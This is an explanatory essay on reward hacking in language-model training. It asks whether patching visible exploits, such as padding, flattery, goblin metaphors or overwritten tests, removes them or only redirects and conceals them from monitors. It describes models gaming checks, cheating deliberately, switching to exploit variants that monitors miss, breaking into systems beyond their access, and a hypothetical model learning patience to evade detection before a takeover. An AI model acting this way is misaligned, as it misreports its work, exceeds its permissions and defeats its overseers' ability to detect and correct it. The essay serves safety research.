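# Does patching each observed reward exploit erase the early warning?

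## What is a reward exploit, and why are mild ones treated as a warning?

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a chatbot might pad its answers because longer answers score better, or a coding model might rewrite the tests that check its code. Developers look for such behaviour and usually change the training when they find it, so that it no longer scores well. But researchers also use the small, visible cases to judge how much trouble to expect from larger, better hidden ones. If a correction removes the visible cases but not their cause, researchers lose that warning even though the problem remains.

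### Training on a stand-in

Large language models first learn to predict text, and developers then adjust them by reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the response a number, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model in this role the *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The number is called the *proxy reward* because it stands in for what the developers want, which nobody can measure directly.

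Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, give the usual training objective, which in slightly fuller notation is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\tilde r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

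Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response that the policy $\pi$ produces, and $\tilde r$ is the proxy reward. The first term is the average proxy reward. The second penalizes drift from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the drift (roughly, how much more probable the policy's typical responses have become), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

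*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) starts from the objective's exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $\exp(\tilde r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, one scores a single point higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The higher-scoring response ends up about seven times as likely as the other. A better argument and a paragraph of filler get the same boost if they earn the same point. *Optimization pressure* is this push towards whatever scores higher, wanted or not. The drift penalty also treats good and bad changes alike, because it measures how far the policy has moved and not in which direction. Wang and colleagues point out that a shift to a flattering tone may incur very little penalty.

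For open-ended tasks such as giving advice, the proxy score usually comes from a *reward model*. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers train the reward model to predict which response people will prefer. For code and mathematics, a program can compute the score by running unit tests (short checks that a piece of code gives the expected output) or by comparing the final answer with a key. Where neither method fits, developers can write a rubric and have another language model, called a judge, grade each response against it.

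Each of these leaves something out. Annotators often mistake length for thoroughness, so a reward model trained on their comparisons learns to reward length. Many different scoring functions also fit the same set of comparisons, and according to Lamparth and colleagues, a larger sample does not settle which is right. A judge's blind spots carry over into its scores. Unit tests check only certain outputs, so a program that works out the answer can get the same mark as one that looks it up.

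A *reward exploit*, or reward hack, is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without doing what the developers want. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the problem as models converging on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward". A stricter, formal definition requires that optimizing the proxy lower the expected true reward. The looser definition is more useful here because a mild exploit may do almost no harm.

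### From padding to tampering

Padding is the standard example of a reward exploit. When a reward model scores longer responses higher, the policy learns to repeat itself and add formatting and empty phrases.

Flattery is a similar exploit, in which the policy gains reward by agreeing with the user rather than by writing longer answers. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a medical chat task that rewards it. Each patient asks a question and suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The policy earns 1 point for matching a physician's reference answer, and half a point for agreeing with the patient when the patient is wrong. A policy that always agrees therefore averages 0.75 points without knowing any medicine, and a policy that gives its own diagnosis has to be right roughly three-quarters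 of the time to do better.

The same researchers built a coding task for the third example, overwritten tests. A solution earns 3 points if it passes the unit tests, but the response can also redefine `run_tests()`, the function that runs them. A new version that checks nothing earns the full reward. This also happens outside experiments built to study it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, describes OpenAI's o3 replacing the equality operator in a programming library so that any comparison of its output with the correct answer came out true.

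A more recent exploit from deployed models is milder than any of these. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage a playful style scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but this did not look especially alarming at the time.

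The habit spread beyond the personality that had been rewarded for it. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two-thirds of its mentions of goblins, yet during training these mentions increased at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy prompt. Model-written text containing goblins then entered later training data. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4. They became more common again in GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. Anyone judging by the lower count in GPT-5.4 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about GPT-5.5.

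*Mild* exploits, like padding, flattery and goblins, do little harm and developers can easily undo them, though the harm depends on the setting, as when a model agrees with a wrong diagnosis. *Severe* exploits deceive people, tamper with the evaluator or harm others. Anthropic, describing its 2024 research on reward tampering, compares a model that alters its own training process to an employee who hacks the payroll system to add a zero to his salary. Overwriting tests is harder to classify. It is a form of tampering, but METR judged the cheating it had seen "relatively benign (if annoying)", since the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways and the model openly described what it was doing.

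*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a briefing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers both the goblins and a case at the harmful end of the range. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been set. According to Rogero, the models had been exploiting an internal OpenAI system for over two months before a crash revealed this. OpenAI revoked their administrator access, fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face followed shortly after.

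### How developers find exploits and patch them

Developers discover some exploits because users complain, as with the goblins, or because a score looks too good. For the rest, they rely on a *monitor*, a classifier or judging model that flags suspected exploits. Wong and colleagues use both a probe, which is a classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, and a language model that reads its responses. A *visible exploit* is one that the developers' current checks detect and count, so which exploits are visible depends on the checks. When METR compared two methods on the same set of runs, its monitor found four real cases and a search for suspiciously high scores found three, with only two in common.

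A *patch* is any change to the reward, the data or the training environment that developers make in response to an exploit they have observed. The main kinds are these:

- Developers can subtract a penalty for the offending feature, as Lamparth and colleagues do when they take off a fixed amount of reward for every hundred tokens (word fragments) in a response.
- They can add corrective data, for instance new comparisons in which the padded or flattering answer loses, and retrain the reward model on them.
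- They can penalize flagged responses, which in *Countdown-Code* (2026), a small test environment for reward hacking, means a flat deduction whenever a check detects a hack.
- They can discard flagged responses, so that the policy learns nothing from them in either direction.
- They can close the loophole itself, by repairing the scoring code or, as OpenAI did with the goblins, by removing the reward signal that favoured the behaviour.

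Penalizing and discarding exploits both depend on the monitor, and an exploit it misses still receives as much reward as before. Closing the loophole removes the reward for that particular behaviour, whether or not the monitor detects it. METR suggests this as the more robust but more difficult option.

### The early-warning argument

The case for paying attention to padding or goblins was never that they do much harm. It goes roughly as follows:

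1. Mild exploits appear before severe ones, or at least before severe ones do serious damage.
2. Mild and severe exploits share a cause.
3. The frequency of mild exploits is therefore evidence about the strength of that cause, and when it falls, the danger of severe exploits has probably fallen too.

METR thinks it is good that the hacking it found was so blatant, since that makes it an "easier-to-spot harbinger of misalignment". *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a reason to expect blatant misbehaviour from AIs whose motives centre on doing well in training and evaluation. Many such AIs care only about scoring well on the current task, not about being caught later, so they should misbehave early and openly. The essay cautions that this misbehaviour may still never look bad enough to make anyone slow down. AIs that seek above all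 to be deployed are an exception, because they have a reason to hide anything that might prevent it.

The second step is harder to assess because "cause" can mean two things. One is the training set-up, in which a model is optimized against an imperfect proxy. Wang and colleagues use this sense when they write that exploits which look different "share a common cause". Ryan Greenblatt takes a similar view in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), which describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and cheat on hard tasks. He attributes most of this to poor incentives in reinforcement learning, which arise from how developers grade work that is difficult to check.

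The cause can also lie in the policy, as a learned tendency to pursue a high score regardless of the task. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a precursor of this kind, which remained in the model when training suppressed the hacking.

Different exploits are informative under each reading. Goblins are good evidence of a careless reward but very weak evidence that a model would tamper with its evaluator. Overwritten tests are stronger evidence about the policy, especially when they come from a model like o3. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan went against the user's intention, and it answered each time that it did. A model can learn to pad its answers without understanding the evaluator at all.

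Patching puts the third step in doubt. Even without patches, the frequency of exploits is an imperfect gauge. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models exploit their rewards more often or less. Patching adds a different problem because it can change the share of exploits that the checks catch. The number of visible exploits is the total multiplied by this share. If nobody acts on the count, the share may stay fairly steady, and a change in the count then reflects a change in the total. But a patch targets something that somebody saw, so it is sure to affect the visible exploits and may or may not affect the rest.

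Suppose a policy produces 100 exploits in every 10,000 responses and the checks catch 60 of them. After a patch, the checks catch 6. The same count of 6 could mean that the total has dropped to 10 and the checks still catch 60% of exploits, or that the total is still 100 because training has produced a different exploit or a form of the old one that the checks miss.

Exploits make products worse, so developers have commercial reasons to deal with them properly. METR allows that more training for compliance, in more varied environments, might be enough to eliminate attempts to exploit automatically scored tasks, but says that if blatant hacking disappeared, the right response would be to check more carefully. Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, but thinks it very likely that similar misbehaviour will persist on tasks that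 are very difficult to check. If he is right, the number of observed exploits will fall soonest where checking is easy, and people will be tempted to assume the improvement applies everywhere. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 forum post, says developers are most likely to try training against the obvious cases, and leaves open whether this teaches models to hide the others.

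## Why might a patch leave the pressure in place?

After a patch, training goes on pushing the policy towards whatever scores highest under the new rules. What the policy does next depends on what else scores well. Suppose developers find a chatbot padding its answers and start to penalize answers that a monitor flags as padded. Four things can happen, alone or in combination:

- *Removal*: the policy stops padding, and no other exploit takes its place.
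- *Redirection*: the policy pads less and flatters more, because flattery still pays.
- *Concealment*: the policy goes on padding in a form the monitor misses, perhaps with plausible but irrelevant detail where it used to repeat itself.
- *Overcorrection*: the policy drops useful material along with the padding, such as a warning that the user needed.

| Outcome | Exploits the checks catch | Exploits the checks miss |
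|---|---|---|
| Removal | Fall and stay low | Fall too |
| Redirection | The patched kind falls; another rises if the checks cover it | Rise if the checks do not cover the new kind |
| Concealment | Fall | Rise as the visible ones fall |
| Overcorrection | Fall | Fall or rise, depending on which other outcome comes with it |

The patched exploit becomes rarer in all four cases, so developers cannot tell from its decline which one has occurred. The least worrying failure is a shift to another visible exploit, because developers can at least see the new exploit and patch it too.

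### The case that the pressure survives

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gives the classic argument for redirection in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and at first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that. The AI moves on to cocaine, and each time the programmers widen the ban, it finds another option. It turns to inventing a new drug that isn't on any list, then to paying humans to administer the heroin, then to advertising voluntary use. After the last ban, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage and all seems well, until it becomes capable enough to prevent further edits and notices that it could alter people's brains directly.

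In symbols, the AI starts round $i$ with preferences $U_i$, and the best option it can find, $X_i$, is one the programmers dislike. They add a penalty $P_i$, which gives

$$U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i$$

and the AI settles on something acceptable. Then its range of options grows. The best option under $U_{i+1}$ is now $X_{i+1}$, which resembles $X_i$ and differs just enough to avoid the penalty. For anyone relying on an early warning, the delay is the important part. Each patch works on the options the AI has at the time, so developers see a quiet period after every round, and the trouble returns when the AI becomes more capable.

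Yudkowsky expects this only under three conditions. First, there must be a search that, when blocked at one option, can find a similar one that meets the same criterion. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbouring options. (In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, you can check every square and confirm that none works almost like the forbidden centre.) Third, the system must lack an exact specification of what people value. Reinforcement learning on a language model plausibly meets all three conditions, with training itself as the search, so the argument doesn't require the model to plan.

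Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied beneath the Arbital article that he agreed with the basic reasoning but saw it as an argument against one kind of design. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximize something and then rule out bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because that looked "totally doomed". Penalties for length and for flagged hacks have roughly this form, although developers apply them to the training score rather than to a goal written into the model.

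John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) describes how fixes can hide problems. In his example, a software executive pays developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the programs fail silently and customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks that training on human ratings works the same way, fixing some problems in the short term and making the rest harder to see. This can happen without anyone intending it, because raters consistently miss some kinds of mistakes and training favours the ones they miss, even in a model with little ability.

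The analogy fits some checks better than others. The executive's developers controlled the error messages, so they could switch them off. A policy has similar control over how it describes its work, but much less over a test that runs its program on fresh inputs.

Wentworth considers the objection that companies create incentives like this all the time and humanity is still here. He answers that large organizations do hide problems, that these sometimes come out only after a disaster, and that people with twentieth-century technology would have found it hard to wipe out the species. A commenter objects that he treats iteration as either working or failing, when human feedback partly fixes problems and partly hides them, and might fix enough. Wentworth replies that companies will train away the easily noticed problems anyway, and that a little more of this training is very unlikely to change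 the outcome. The effect on the early warning depends on how much patching fixes relative to how much it hides, which can't be determined from an analogy with companies.

Ajeya Cotra's argument depends on a much more capable model. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), she imagines a company, Magma, that uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on many kinds of task. Alex plans creatively and understands how its training works, including its raters' psychology. When Magma's researchers catch bad behaviour, they give it negative reward, create situations that tempt Alex to repeat it, and then test Alex on other situations they kept out of training. Cotra expects that this would eventually stop Alex from misbehaving in any test the researchers can set up.

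Cotra thinks such fixes would only "change the nature of the game Alex plays". If Magma hires more careful raters, Alex does best by finding out what they miss. If Magma constructs temptations, it does best by working out which situations are real. Cotra says that penalizing warning signs, such as an early, clumsy attempt to seize power, would probably "select for patience", because Alex would then score highest by avoiding anything that people could later discover and punish. That strategy still allows a takeover too fast for anyone to punish.

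In Cotra's scenario, even if Magma eliminated every situation in which Alex could see that deception would earn more reward, an honest policy would only match the reward of one that kept looking for such situations. Cotra assumes that Magma makes only the most basic and obvious safety efforts, and even then she isn't confident of the conclusion. Her argument also requires a model that can judge when people are likely to catch it, so Wentworth's argument, which has no such requirement, is more relevant to padding and flattery.

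### The case that patching works

An exploit attracts the policy only while it earns more reward than honest work on the same task. If a patch leaves no other exploit that does, the pressure to exploit disappears rather than moving elsewhere. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* advises, "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". This is sound, but developers can follow it only for actions that they recognize as bad, or for scoring rules that they can make hard to cheat.

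The pressure to cheat also weakens as models get better at the work. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a test in which METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it did. After a few failed attempts to optimize the script, the model rewrote it to copy the reference model and add random noise, so that the copy would look trained. A model that could have sped up the script would have had less to gain from faking the training.

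Optimists also expect models to learn general lessons from specific corrections. Yudkowsky argues that this is harder than it seems. The instruction "Do this, but not in some weird and worthless way" sounds simple to people because a word like "worthless" sums up an enormous amount of detail about what they value, and a set of labelled examples is unlikely to cover all of it. Language models, however, learn from a vast amount of human writing and may already have a usable version of the concept. For example, o3 could tell METR that its cheating was unwanted. Corrections might then only have to connect the model's behaviour to that concept. But o3 had cheated anyway, so having the concept isn't enough to prevent cheating.

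Like the optimists, Cotra expects larger models to carry a lesson such as "don't say racist things" from one context to another more readily than smaller ones. She also expects ordinary corrections to eliminate the great majority of safety problems unrelated to takeover, such as prejudiced speech or erratically deleting a codebase. Corrections would presumably eliminate padding too. They might not stop models from telling raters what they want to hear, because on her account this still earns reward wherever the raters are wrong.

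Some people have suggested to her that honesty or obedience may be an especially simple strategy, and that training would therefore favour it even if exploiting the reward got somewhat more reward. She considers this dangerous to rely on, because it requires a training process that is powerful enough to produce transformative AI but consistently fails to find a strategy with higher reward.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) defends a moderate version of the optimists' view. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The post tentatively recommends that developers be more open to training on proxies for good behaviour, because this can help produce the behaviour itself, but it acknowledges that such training also partly optimizes for disguised misbehaviour. Critics worry that developers will use this training to deal with everyday product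 problems and lose readable evidence of anything worse.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to Wentworth, is less hopeful. It discusses whether developers could start with an AI that accepts correction in situations resembling its training data and carefully iterate towards one that accepts correction everywhere. Its author thinks trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

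Experience with patching may not settle the dispute. Researchers could train out one bad behaviour after another, see no similar ones recur, and eventually find no more, either because patching works or because a capable model has learned to anticipate the tests. Cotra warned in 2022 that both sides might go on citing the same evidence for years.

### What an exploit is worth

A small calculation shows where the two sides differ. Take a coding task on which honest attempts succeed 30% of the time and earn 1 point when they do, so that honest work is worth 0.3 points on average. An exploit earns 1 point if the monitor misses it and −1 if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches a fraction $d$ of exploits, the average exploit is worth

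$$(1-d)\cdot 1 + d\cdot(-1) = 1-2d$$

This is more than 0.3 only when $d$ is below 0.35, so a monitor that catches 40% of exploits makes cheating worse than an honest attempt, even though it misses most of them. The optimists' case also gets stronger as the model improves. If honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, cheating beats an honest attempt only when the monitor catches fewer than one in ten exploits.

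Suppose the exploit has two variants. The monitor catches 90% of the first, which is worth −0.8, and 10% of the second, which is worth 0.8. If the policy uses them equally often, the average detection rate is 50%, above the required 35%, and their average value is zero. But training acts on individual responses, and the second variant still earns half a point more than honest work.

Out of 100 exploits, 50 of each variant, the monitor catches 45 of the first and 5 of the second. If the policy then switches entirely to the second variant and still produces 100 exploits, the monitor catches 10. Detected exploits fall from 50 to 10 even though the policy cheats as often as before.

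Developers could respond with a heavier penalty. If a caught exploit loses 6 points, the second variant is worth 0.3, no better than honest work. But monitors also flag honest work. Suppose this one wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, and each of those loses 6 points too. Honest work is then worth slightly less than zero, and the second variant, which usually escapes the monitor, is again the best choice. The policy would also learn to avoid whatever makes honest solutions look suspicious, some of which may be useful. A heavier penalty also has no effect on a variant that the monitor never catches.

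| Behaviour | Penalty of 1, no false alarms | Penalty of 6, 5% false alarms | Loophole closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.3 | −0.015 | 0.3 |
| Exploit caught 90% of the time | −0.8 | −5.3 | 0 |
| Exploit caught 10% of the time | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

Closing the loophole avoids these problems, because no variant of the exploit then earns a reward. In the coding task that Wong and colleagues built, for example, developers could run the tests from a copy that the response cannot redefine. That would defeat every method of overwriting `run_tests()`, including methods nobody had thought of. It would not stop a program from looking up the expected outputs, which exploits a different gap in the scoring. Yudkowsky recommends going further and having an AI choose only among strategies that people have approved, so that its safety doesn't depend on a complete list of the bad ones.

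### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the policy has already tried both variants. Training can reinforce only the responses a policy produces, so an exploit worth 0.8 points has no effect if the policy never produces it. A patch may therefore last longer than you would expect from the payoffs, particularly if the drift penalty keeps the policy close to where it started. This protection is probably getting weaker. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, earlier systems usually found exploits by accident, through random exploration, while recent models often reason about the evaluation and cheat on purpose. A model that does this can go straight to the variant the monitor misses.

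The two variants are also unlikely to be independent, since the same network produces both. If the model has learned them as two examples of cheating, a penalty on one could make the other rarer. But reward for the variant the monitor misses could encourage cheating in general, including the kind it catches. The payoffs don't show which effect is stronger.

The same post proposes an experiment to find out. Researchers would train a model in environments with many possible exploits and sort the exploits using two evaluators, one more capable than the other. Both evaluators can detect the easy exploits, but only the stronger one can detect the hard ones, unless the model openly mentions what it is doing. The researchers would then train against only the easy exploits and measure how often the hard ones occur. If the hard exploits also became rarer, the model would have learned something more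 general than which exploits to avoid. If they held steady or increased, a developer with only the weaker evaluator would see fewer exploits and wrongly conclude that the problem was going away.

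## Where does the pressure go when length is penalized?

Length is the easiest exploit to measure, because a program can count the tokens in an answer, and developers have been correcting for it for years. If patches redirect optimization pressure, the evidence should be easiest to find here.

### How length came to pay

Reward models learn to favour length from a fairly weak human preference for longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that always picking the longer answer would match about 57% of human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between two models' answers. But reward models can rely on length much more than people do.

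*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of answers that a language model had rewritten to differ mainly in one feature. The models preferred the wordier answer in 60.1% of the pairs that varied length. The other features were list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average across all five, having more of a feature correlated positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36) and weakly negatively with human choices (−0.12).

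An obvious remedy is to balance the comparisons so that length no longer predicts the winner. As Lamparth and colleagues report, Singhal and colleagues tried this in 2024 on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between answers to questions. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Bu and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on the same data and lost only 3.2 points of accuracy. But the policy they trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers of 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning, and a judging model favored the uncorrected policy more often than this one.

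Later methods leave the comparisons unchanged. Some split the reward model into two outputs, one of which captures the effect of length and is then thrown away. Others estimate how much length adds to the score and subtract it afterwards. The simplest method penalizes the policy for every token it writes.

### A penalty on every token

Lamparth and colleagues tested the simple version on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. For each training prompt the policy wrote four answers, and the update favoured those that scored above the group's average. The score was

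$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

where $R_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the score from a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, $n_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 8$, cutting 25 tokens gains the policy 2 points. The researchers used strengths of 0, 4 and 8 and trained four policies at each, with different random seeds, for 600 steps.

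They then gave the policies several tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In TriviaQA, the policy answers trivia questions in its own words and states how likely it is to be right, and another language model grades the answers. To measure sycophancy, the researchers have a simulated user question the policy's first answer and count how often the policy abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.

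| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

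The fifth row gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that the policy's stated confidence is no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

At the heaviest penalty, the policy wrote shorter answers, as intended, and its MMLU score held up. But it also got many more trivia questions wrong while reporting slightly higher confidence in its answers. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the patch a success. Sycophancy rates did not change reliably, although the policy was already sycophantic so often before training that the rates had little room to rise.

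The unpenalized runs show that the penalty caused the damage. Policies trained the same way but without the penalty, using the same prompts and reward model, kept their original confidence and trivia accuracy. Comparing the penalized policies only with the original model could not have ruled out that some other part of reinforcement learning had changed their confidence.

The size of the damage is much less certain. The 95% interval for trivia accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52 at the heaviest penalty, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 with no penalty. Every policy answered the same number of questions, so most of the extra width must come from differences between the four runs. At the middle penalty, the interval (0.47 to 0.57) includes the unpenalized average, so the experiment doesn't show clear harm there.

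### Why other features move

A reward model's score depends on many features that each carry some information about quality. Longer answers are often more complete, and confident answers are more often right. These features also tend to occur together, so changing one usually changes others. Length and confidence, for example, are linked because models tend to qualify and elaborate on uncertain answers, which makes them longer.

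Reward models also give hedged answers lower scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one from the length experiment, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to otherwise identical answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge was added to the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Under a length penalty, a hedge therefore reduces the policy's reward both by adding tokens and by sounding unsure.

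Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction's effects on the trained policy by whether the true reward goes up or down and whether any undesirable feature other than the targeted one has drifted. The true reward is what the developers actually want.

| True reward | No drift in other features | Drift in at least one other feature |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
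| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Successful mitigation corresponds to removal, and the substitution cells correspond to redirection. In a contaminated success, the policy picks up a new bad habit that lowers quality less than the old one did, so anyone who looks only at overall quality will count it as a plain success. Concealment has no cell because the table assumes that every feature that matters can be measured. The researchers add that the cell a result falls into can depend on the data used to estimate the bias, such as whether people or a language model labelled it. They also prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers can't always distinguish the outcomes.

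The heaviest length penalty is classified as harmful substitution because confidence rose and trivia accuracy fell. This classification depends on treating trivia accuracy as the true reward. If MMLU were used instead, the same runs would count as neutral.

### Side effect or new exploit?

The researchers interpret their result as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. A more mundane explanation is that a short answer has less room for qualifications and supporting facts, so anything that shortens answers might make a model sound surer, even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores.

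A simplified model that Lamparth and colleagues use in one of their proofs shows how this could happen. Suppose each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a true quality, measured so that each averages zero and has a standard deviation of one in the starting model's answers. The proxy reward is the sum of all three, and the patch removes length from the sum. If the features follow a normal distribution, the average of feature $j$ after training changes by

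$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\rho_{1j}}{\beta}$$

Here $\rho_{1j}$ is the correlation between length and feature $j$ in the starting model's answers, and $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. If $\beta$ is 1 and longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.3, then removing the reward for length raises average confidence by 0.3 standard deviations. If length also has a correlation of 0.2 with quality, then quality falls by 0.2 standard deviations.

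The reward for confidence pushes the policy equally hard before and after the patch, so it cancels out of the difference and doesn't appear in this formula. Confidence would rise just as much if the reward model gave it no weight. This would still count as harmful substitution under the table's definition, which covers any drift in another undesirable feature, whether or not training has found a new way to earn reward. The formula simplifies real training, where a policy may also discover confident phrasings that the starting model rarely used.

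The measurements fit the side-effect explanation because most of the increase in overconfidence came from lost accuracy. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 at the heaviest penalty. The fall in accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and the rise in confidence for only 0.04. A policy that had learned to overstate its confidence for reward would probably show a larger rise in confidence.

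There was also little padding to remove. Unpenalized training added only 12 tokens to the average answer, perhaps because it cut answers off at 256 tokens. The reward model's developers had already selected its training data to reduce the preference for verbosity. The middle penalty brought the average down to 188 tokens, close to the original 192, without clear harm. Only the heaviest penalty, which brought the average down to 170, caused statistically clear damage. Because that penalty did more than undo the exploit, the damage looks at least partly like overcorrection.

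Neither explanation easily accounts for the fall in trivia accuracy. A trivia answer is usually a name or a date, which should fit in a shorter response, though accuracy could still fall if the policy had previously worked out its answers in writing. There is also no obvious reason for a wrong name to earn more reward than a right one. More frequent refusals would also lower accuracy. The researchers did not measure whether the penalized policies refused more often, but they think it unlikely.

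It would help to prompt the unpenalized policies for answers of about 170 tokens and see whether their confidence and accuracy change in the same way. It would also help to train with the length penalty but without the reward model. If confidence rose as much in those runs, the reward model's higher scores for confident answers could not be responsible. Lamparth and colleagues suggest a different check: measuring how much stated confidence raises the reward model's score when length is held constant. That would show that the incentive exists, but the policy could still have become more confident for another reason.

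Which explanation is right matters for the early warning. If the damage is a side effect of the penalty, it should depend on the penalty's strength, and a milder one might avoid it. If training instead finds whatever behavior still earns reward, a milder penalty only delays the problem, and a new penalty on confidence would shift the policy to another exploit. The experiment shows that a length patch can look successful and still make a model worse, but not that a fixed amount of pressure has to go somewhere.

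The result also comes from one experiment, on one small model with one reward model and one set of prompts. The closest thing to a replication is by Miao and colleagues (2025), who, according to Lamparth and colleagues, applied the same kind of penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. Judged answer quality still declined late in training, and the remaining exploit was excessive refusal, which is nearly the opposite of overconfidence. But Miao and colleagues showed the excessive refusal only through examples and did not compare it with refusals from an unpenalized policy. If both results hold up, developers can't assume they know in advance which feature to watch.

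The reward model in the length experiment had other weaknesses that a policy could exploit. In a separate audit that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the reward model rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that a stronger language model marked down, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official. The length experiment did not measure whether the policies learned any of these features.

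### Two corrections that look better than they are

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections without training a policy. They used best-of-N selection, in which a small model wrote 64 answers to each prompt and a reward model picked the one with the highest score. This puts pressure on the reward in a single step, so any flaw in the reward affects which answer wins.

The first correction, from Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a curve for how score varies with length across a large collection of scored answers, then subtracts it. It worked very well by its own measure, which pools answers to different prompts. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But selection only compares answers to the same prompt. Among those answers, the average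 strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three of the reward models switched from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones.

This might happen if some prompts both call for long answers and tend to receive high scores. The curve attributes the high scores to length, so the correction lowers the score of the longer answer to every prompt, including prompts where length had not raised the score.

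The second correction, from Fein and colleagues, finds the direction in the reward model's activations that separates long answers from short ones and removes it before the model computes a score. The table gives the correlation between reward and length within each prompt, and how often the corrected reward model's choice beat the uncorrected one's in a length-adjusted comparison.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After subtracting the curve | After removing the direction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
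|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI, 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
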